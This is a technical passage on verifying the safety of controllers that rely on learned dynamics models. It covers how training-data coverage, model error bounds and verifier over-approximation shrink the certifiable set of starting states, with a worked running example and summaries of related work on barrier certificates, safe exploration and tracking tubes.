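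An almost correct W can fail this check. Suppose the learned set in the running example extends to 0.82 instead of 0.8. The strongest covered push moves the state from 0.82 to 0.83, outside the set, and the system leaves the data at step 6. Even a set that ends exactly at 0.8 passes only if ε is zero, because the strongest covered push can hold the state at 0.8 but can't move it inward.

Recent methods combine training with verification, though for other kinds of certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the training loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier certificate is valid. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains a controller so that one reachable set eventually fits inside the one before it.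 In one run, the set at step 23 lay inside the set at step 22, which proved that the system could never leave the step-22 set. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses sampled trajectories instead of a model and gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof.

One can also compute the invariant set directly. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that no controller can make certain sets invariant, and that it is unclear how to construct a suitable set for learned dynamics. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) constructs such sets without tying them to one controller. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, say that this method's mixed-integer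 programs limit it to piecewise-linear networks and make larger networks difficult to handle.

Their own method accepts other activation functions. It divides the permitted states into boxes and searches for a single action for each box that takes the whole box into the union of the boxes not yet discarded. To do this, it bounds the next state between functions that are linear in the action. These bounds divide the possible actions into finitely many regions, and all actions in a region give the same answer, so testing one per region is enough. If no action works, the algorithm halves the box and tries again, and it discards boxes that still fail at a minimum size. It repeats this process until it discards no more boxes. The union of the remaining boxes is provably invariant under the learned dynamics, because each box has an action that keeps the system inside the union. Stopping earlier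 would give a set that is too large, as with the backup. A second algorithm finds boxes from which no action can keep the system within the permitted states. Boxes that neither algorithm settles stay undecided.

The computation took less than four seconds on a lane-keeping model with a very small network. On a model of an agent moving through a turbulent flow, with three hidden layers of 256 units, it took 80 seconds with 1,024 grid divisions per side and 34 minutes with 4,096. Both models have two state coordinates. As with other grid methods, the computation would be far harder for a system with a dozen coordinates.

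Ye and colleagues choose the permitted states by hand, without reference to the training data, but their method also accepts unions of boxes, so an engineer could permit only the grid cells that contain data. The algorithm would also have to restrict each box to the actions recorded there, because coverage concerns state-action pairs. Ye and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work. Widening each predicted box by ε before the test should keep the result valid for the true system, because the algorithm already picks one action that has to work for the whole box.

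For systems that work from camera images, the certificate applies to a compressed latent state, so an error in the latent dynamics can invalidate it for the real machine. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier function on latent states still gives an invariant safe set for the original system if this error is small enough. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the barrier function's margin from the unsafe set must be proportional to the error. To use either result, an engineer must first bound the latent model's error.

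## How much does the restriction shrink what can be proved, and what wins it back?

Requiring every state-action pair to stay in the covered region D shrinks the *certifiable initial set*, which is the set of starting states for which a proof succeeds. It can also limit how many steps a proof can cover, since a proof that succeeds for three steps may fail for ten. In the running example, the certifiable initial set is an interval centred on zero, so we can measure the loss by how much its half-width shrinks.

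### Working back from the edge of the data

Let c_k be the largest |x| from which every pair from step 0 to step k provably lies in D. Since D contains no failure states, these runs are also safe. At k = 0, only the starting pair has to lie in D, so c₀ = 1.

From a start x above 0.4, the controller subtracts 0.4 and the model error can add up to ε, so the next state is at most 1.5x − 0.4 + ε. That state must lie within c_k if the remaining k steps are to stay covered, which gives

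c_{k+1} = (c_k + 0.4 − ε) / 1.5.

Below 0.4, the controller subtracts x instead of 0.4, and the rule becomes c_{k+1} = 2(c_k − ε). The table shows the half-widths that these two rules give.

| Model error bound ε | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.889 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.867 | 0.778 | 0.719 | 0.607 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.578 | 0.410 | 0.4 |
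| 0.21 | 0.793 | 0.656 | 0.564 | 0.357 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.437 | none | none |

For ε up to 0.2, c_k settles at 0.8 − 2ε. Beyond 0.8, the true system grows whatever the controller does. The error bound takes 2ε off each end, twice as much as eroding D once would, because a start needs a margin for an error at every later step. The dynamics multiply the difference between two starts by 1.5 per step, so an error at step k requires a margin of only ε/1.5ᵏ at the start, and these margins add up to 2ε.

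### Why nothing is left above 0.2

At ε = 0.2, the system provably stays in the data forever from any start up to 0.4, but this no longer holds for any start, including zero, once ε is 0.21.

The reason is that the controller can bring the state at most 0.2 closer to zero in one step. It does this from 0.4, where the next state without error is 0.2. It makes less progress nearer zero, where it pushes more weakly, and further out, where the dynamics push back harder. An error above 0.2 can therefore outweigh the controller at every state. For the state to stay within an interval [−c, c], the controller has to hold it at the ends, which requires c to lie between 2ε and 0.8 − 2ε. These limits meet at 0.4 when ε reaches 0.2, and no c satisfies both for larger ε.

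A short proof can succeed even when errors could later drive the state out of the training data. At ε = 0.21, the worst possible errors take 13 steps to drive a state that starts at zero out of the data, so a ten-step proof still succeeds from every starting state up to 0.357.

Smaller model errors are enough to prevent proofs of reaching a target than to prevent proofs of staying in the data. In the reach-avoid problem, the target is |x| at most 0.1. Errors of size ε can hold the state at 2ε indefinitely, so when ε is 0.05 or more, no proof can show that the system reaches the target from outside it. At ε = 0.05, the system still provably stays in the data from any starting point up to 0.7.

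### Four sources of loss

The certifiable set shrinks for four reasons: the dynamics push trajectories outwards, the training data cover only a limited region, the model may be wrong by up to ε, and the verifier over-approximates. The next table shows the effect of adding these one at a time, with ε = 0.1.

| What the proof has to allow for | Half-width, 3 steps | Half-width, for ever |
|---|---|---|
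| Exact dynamics and the failure states | 1.007 | 0.8 |
| The edge of the data as well | 0.859 | 0.8 |
| A model error of 0.1 as well | 0.719 | 0.6 |
| Separate bounds on state and action as well | 0.002 | none |

The loss from outward-pushing dynamics comes from the system itself, so more data or computing can't remove it. Failure begins at 1.5, but the true system fails within three steps when it starts beyond 1.007. A system whose state grew by a factor of 1.2 per step instead of 1.5 would not have this loss, because the same controller would hold every state in [−1, 1].

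Whether stopping the proof at the edge of the data excludes safe starts depends on the machine. In the running example, it excludes none over an infinite horizon, because the starts beyond 0.8 fail anyway. The machine that saturates at |x| = 1 would produce the same recordings but never fails, so for that machine the proof unnecessarily excludes every start between 0.8 and 1.

The loss from ε is real only if errors that large occur. Here g equals f on the data, so an ε of 0.1 could only come from a loose bound, and the 0.2 it takes off each end would be an artefact. Bounds computed in practice can also be loose. On the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues computed a bound of 0.134, about twelve times the largest deviation they report. That gap doesn't prove the bound was loose, because their runs may have missed the worst pairs.

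Over-approximation is always an artefact of the verifier. The crude verifier in the last row ignores that the controller opposes the state, so its intervals grow by a factor of 2.5 per step. Splitting the interval at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 at every step recovers the full 0.719 for three steps. Recovering 0.6 indefinitely also requires splits at −0.2 and 0.2.

Close to the collapse, however, removing slack requires finer pieces. At ε = 0.19, the verifier can prove the lasting interval of 0.42 only if the pieces between −0.4 and 0.4 are at most 0.03 wide. At ε = 0.2, no finite number of pieces is enough for this verifier. A tool that tracks how the action depends on the state would avoid the problem.

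An engineer can find out which loss applies to a rejected start by simulating the model from it. If the model's own trajectory leaves D, neither a smaller ε nor finer computation will help. If the trajectory leaves D only when the engineer adds errors of up to ε at each step, a smaller ε might help. If a thorough search finds no errors of that size that push the trajectory out of D, the verifier's slack probably caused the rejection.

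### The cost of dimension

Ten evenly spaced points, from −0.9 to 0.9, cover the interval [−1, 1] to within 0.1. Covering d state and action dimensions to the same precision on each axis takes 10ᵈ points. With two state dimensions and two action dimensions, that is 10,000 points, close to the 9,000 training points that Knuth and colleagues used for their two-dimensional test system. With six of each, it is a trillion points, which would take about 317 years to record at 100 transitions a second.

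Even that many points is too few if the error bound uses straight-line distance. With twelve coordinates, a pair that is 0.1 from the nearest grid point along every axis is about 0.35 from it in a straight line. Reducing that distance to 0.1 takes 35 points per axis, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ in total.

The share of states that can be certified also shrinks. In a machine made of six independent copies of the running example, with no model error, the lasting set covers 80% of each state variable's range but only 26% of the six-dimensional volume. With ε = 0.1 in each copy, it covers 60% of each range and under 5% of the volume.

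Using a single ε for all coordinates can be especially harmful when their ranges differ. In the quadrotor data of Knuth and colleagues, three tilt angles each range from −0.157 to 0.157 radians. If D had been the box of sampled values, eroding it by 0.134 on each side would have left 15% of each angle's range and 0.3% of the volume the three angles span. Their D avoids this loss because it is a union of balls that extends beyond the box, but it relies on the Lipschitz bound holding outside the box.

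The training data don't have to fill a whole box of states and actions if the machine only needs to make certain motions. The robot-arm data of Knuth and colleagues have 14 coordinates but include only 2,475 training pairs, because they stay close to expert trajectories. The rope modeled by Chou and colleagues has 22 state variables and two actions, but they trained their model on only 41,000 pairs, half from three demonstrations and half from random perturbations around them. These data support proofs only for motions close to the demonstrations.

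It also helps if the model's error changes slowly. For the rope, the estimated Lipschitz constant of the error was 0.023, so balls of radius 0.5 added at most about 0.012 to the error bound. Halving this constant lets the spacing between samples double for a given tolerance, which greatly reduces the data needed when there are many coordinates.

### Recordings that leave room to steer

Two data sets can cover the same states and yield very different invariant sets. Kang and colleagues show this with a linear system that has two state coordinates and one action, and spirals outwards without control. They compare two data distributions, both with states spread evenly over a bounded area. The actions are random and centred on zero in one distribution, and are the output of a stabilizing controller plus noise in the other.

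The paper then computes a Lyapunov density model, whose level sets are invariant sets of covered pairs, on a grid of about four million cells. With data from random actions, the invariant set at a high density cut-off is very small, because most of the actions in the dense region are too weak to stop the spiral. With data from the stabilizing controller, most of the dense region is invariant. The paper shows both results as pictures and gives no volumes.

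In the running example, suppose random actions are dense only for |u| at most 0.1. A push of 0.1 can hold the state at 0.2 but no further out, so the lasting set covers a fifth of the recorded states. Suppose instead that the dense actions lie within 0.1 of the usual controller's, still with |u| at most 0.4. A push of 0.4 is then available wherever it is needed, so the lasting set covers four fifths of the recorded states.

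Data from good controllers can also lack information that a dynamics model needs. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) trains a model on camera images from a simulated car that avoids an obstacle, using only runs without collisions. The data cover the states near the obstacle well but contain little variety in steering there, since any other steering would have ended in a crash. A model trained on such data may respond too weakly to steering, so its predictions can look familiar but be wrong, as with the earlier model in which actions do nothing.

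The density cut-off also determines how much a controller can do. Kang and colleagues varied it on the simulated hopper. With the loosest setting the robot fell over, with a middle setting it hopped to its target, and with the strictest it stood still. Across the settings they tried, strict ones led to both a low failure rate and a low reward. A proof that required only coverage would succeed for the motionless robot, but a reach-avoid proof would fail because the robot never reaches its target.

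### Exploring without leaving the safe set

*Safe exploration* adds training data while staying inside a region that is already certified. In the running example, suppose the machine can push with up to 0.5 but nobody has recorded a push above 0.4. Suppose also that the model's error grows by at most 1 per unit of distance from the data.

At a state of 0.6, an engineer can try a push of 0.5. The nearest recorded pair is 0.1 away, so the model's error is at most 0.1. The model predicts a next state of 0.4, so the true one is between 0.3 and 0.5, well inside the lasting set.

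Once similar tests have covered the stronger push for all states up to 0.8, the engineer can go slightly further out. From 0.8, the familiar action −0.38 leads to 0.82, and from there a push of 0.5 brings the state back to between 0.71 and 0.75. Repeating this moves the certified edge towards 1, where a push of 0.5 can only just hold the state. The steps have to get shorter because, by the same calculation, each can cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance.

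Berkenkamp and colleagues automate this with a Gaussian process and a Lyapunov function. They start with a controller that is known to work in a small region. In each round, their method finds the largest level set on which the Lyapunov function decreases even under the most pessimistic predictions the model allows. Among the state-action pairs whose next state provably remains in that set, it measures the one where the model is least certain, then updates the model. The certified controller serves as a backup whenever exploration reaches the edge of the set.

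With high probability, the exploration provably never leaves the region from which the true system returns to its target. After a finite number of measurements, the explored set is at least as large as the one an ideal learner could reach from the same start, given the effect of each safe action to within a chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that exploration can reach every state in the certified region, which may be false on a real machine.

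The paper tests a practical version on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright with limited torque. After 50 measurements, the certified region was visibly larger and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The paper shows this growth only in a figure.

The practical version gives up the guarantee of full exploration. It also sets the width of the confidence intervals to two standard deviations instead of the larger value the theory requires. The decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but a proof requires it to hold at all states simultaneously.

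Later work extends the theory. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* proves that a system can explore as far as safety permits, up to a tolerance, by following only plans that are safe under every dynamics function still consistent with the data. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) covers noisy systems, with a method that tries only controls whose trajectories will probably stay safe and end in a region where the experiment can restart.

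All these methods need a safe starting point. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies this requirement as one of two practical bottlenecks for methods that expand a safe set. The other is that Lipschitz bounds, grids and uncertainty margins make the certified set too small, and many ways of estimating uncertainty also scale badly to complex robots.

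*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* points out that the safe zone and the model restrict each other, since a system can collect data only where it is safe and can prove safety only where it has data. Exploration ends when neither can improve the other, and more time won't help. For example, if the machine that saturates at |x| = 1 can push only with 0.4, safe exploration will never reveal that all its states are safe, because that would require letting the state pass 1, which the existing data can't prove to be safe.

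### Narrower tubes around a plan

Making better use of existing data can also recover lost space. A *tracking tube* is a region around a planned trajectory that provably contains the actual trajectory. A narrower tube lets the plan go closer to the edge of the data.

Chou and colleagues build their tubes with a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance under which the controller draws neighbouring trajectories of the model together at a rate λ. The model's error acts as a disturbance, and a disturbance of constant size d can push the system at most about d/λ from its plan, times a factor that depends on the metric. The planner accepts a motion only if the whole tube, with an allowance for feedback corrections, fits inside D and avoids the obstacles.

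Their local error bound, described earlier, lets the tube narrow where the model is accurate. When they instead planned inside D with a uniform bound equal to the largest training error, the planner failed to find a route in 19 of 50 trials with a simulated car and in all 65 with a quadrotor. With the local bound, it found a route every time, and neither vehicle left its tube. As the rope test showed, this uniform bound can also be too small, and a larger, valid one would have ruled out still more plans.

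The tubes can still limit how long a plan can be. As the system strays from its plan, it can meet larger model errors, which weakens the contraction. The effective rate is

λ − L √(m₁/m₂) (1 + δ),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the model error, m₁ and m₂ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the metric over D, and δ limits how much feedback the controller applies per unit of deviation. For the quadrotor, the published constants give 0.09 − 0.007 × 7.26 × 2.96, or about −0.06. A negative rate means that the computed tube keeps widening as the plan gets longer, so D eventually has no room for it. The plans in the experiments evidently ended before that happened.

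The radius r of the balls that make up D also affects planning. Small balls can leave D in separate pieces. Larger balls raise the error bound, which widens the tubes. Chou and colleagues start from the smallest radius that makes D connected. If the contraction condition holds there, they enlarge the balls and choose the radius that leaves the most room after subtracting the tube and the feedback correction under unfavourable conditions. If the condition fails, they shrink the balls until it holds, and may then have to plan within one piece at a time.

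The guarantee is statistical. For the car and the quadrotor, it depends on five estimated quantities, each with a stated confidence of 97.5%, so the combined confidence is about 88% if the estimates are independent.

### Where should new data go?

A failed proof shows where a trajectory first leaves the data. For the start 0.95 in the running example, that is the pair (1.025, −0.4). Recording new data elsewhere may enlarge the certifiable set more than recording it there. The table starts from the case with ε = 0.1 and makes one change at a time.

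| Change | Half-width, 3 steps | Half-width, for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.6 |
| Record states out to 1.4 | 0.837 | 0.6 |
| Record pushes up to 0.5 and let the controller use them | 0.859 | 0.8 |
| Record more densely, halving ε to 0.05 | 0.789 | 0.7 |

Recording states beyond the edge helps only with short horizons, since the dynamics still carry those states outwards. It is also the most dangerous option, because 1.4 is close to failure. Stronger pushes help most in both columns, although the failed proof doesn't identify them. To find such pairs, a tool would have to search for missing actions that could have kept the trajectory inside. The backup for Lyapunov density models could help, because it identifies the covered pairs from which every route eventually leaves the data. Recording new actions at those states might add a route that stays inside.

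A brief search of work up to October 2026 found no measurement of how much the certifiable set of a learned dynamics model grows when engineers collect data where proofs fail. The closest match was *Active Sampling-based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2017), which trains a classifier to separate the conditions under which a system meets its requirements from those under which it doesn't. It chooses each new simulation or test by how much the result is expected to change the classifier. This reduced misclassification in several case studies, but according to the paper, the classifier can still label an unsafe condition safe. A proof would therefore still need a bound on the classifier's error.

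### Changing the controller

A different controller can enlarge the certifiable set without any new data. In the running example, the controller could push more firmly near zero:

u = −clip(1.5x, −0.4, 0.4).

The new controller's actions stay within the recorded range, and for |x| up to 0.267 it cancels the state completely, leaving only the model error. An interval [−c, c] now lasts if c is between ε and 0.8 − 2ε, which raises the limit on ε from 0.2 to 0.267. At ε = 0.25, a system that starts in [−0.3, 0.3] provably stays there, whereas the old controller had no lasting interval. The new controller can also guarantee reaching the target for ε up to 0.1, twice the old limit. It doesn't enlarge the lasting set for ε below 0.2, because the strongest covered push determines the edge of that set, and both controllers already apply that push at the edge.

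Berkenkamp and colleagues aim to choose the controller with the largest certified region. Finding it exactly is intractable, so they train a neural controller to perform well, with a penalty where the Lyapunov function might fail to decrease, and then compute the certified region. If the region has shrunk, they can return to the previous controller. This check matters because a penalty alone doesn't guarantee safety, as the block-plucking test showed.

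Training a controller to stay within the model's data can also produce the motionless hopper. The training therefore needs to measure progress as well as coverage, and the trained controller needs a reach-avoid proof.

### A rough physical model outside the data

An engineer who knows some physics doesn't have to treat everything outside the data as unknown. Suppose that in the running example the machine can push with up to 0.6. No recording contains such a push, but the equations of motion predict its effect to within 0.1. The controller could use the ordinary pushes up to |x| = 0.8 and the strong one beyond. A push of 0.6 with an error of 0.1 can hold any state up to

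(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 1,

so the lasting set grows from 0.8 to the whole recorded range of states. With an error of η instead of 0.1, the limit is 1.2 − 2η. The rough model is therefore worth using as long as its error is below 0.2, even though the learned model is exact on the data.

The proof changes only slightly. The verifier widens each next state by the error bound for the pair that produced it, which is small inside the data and larger outside, and stops the proof if a pair has no bound. The earlier induction still works, but it now shows that the system stays where somebody can justify an error bound, not that it stays inside the data. Outside the data, that justification has to come from physics or separate tests.

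Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment also started from a rough physical model, with too low a mass and no friction. They didn't run the experiment without this model, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, take a statistical approach to planning outside the training data. They learn how the size of the model's error varies with state and action, and calibrate this estimate with a form of conformal prediction that gives some calibration samples more weight than others. A planner then keeps the resulting reachable sets away from the constraints. In simulations that included a car with four state coordinates and a quadcopter with twelve, they report better safety than with fixed error bounds, especially outside the data. Their guarantee holds with a stated probability and accounts for how the data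 distribution changes along the trajectory. A verifier that needs a bound for every state-action pair would still need a physical argument where there are no calibration samples.
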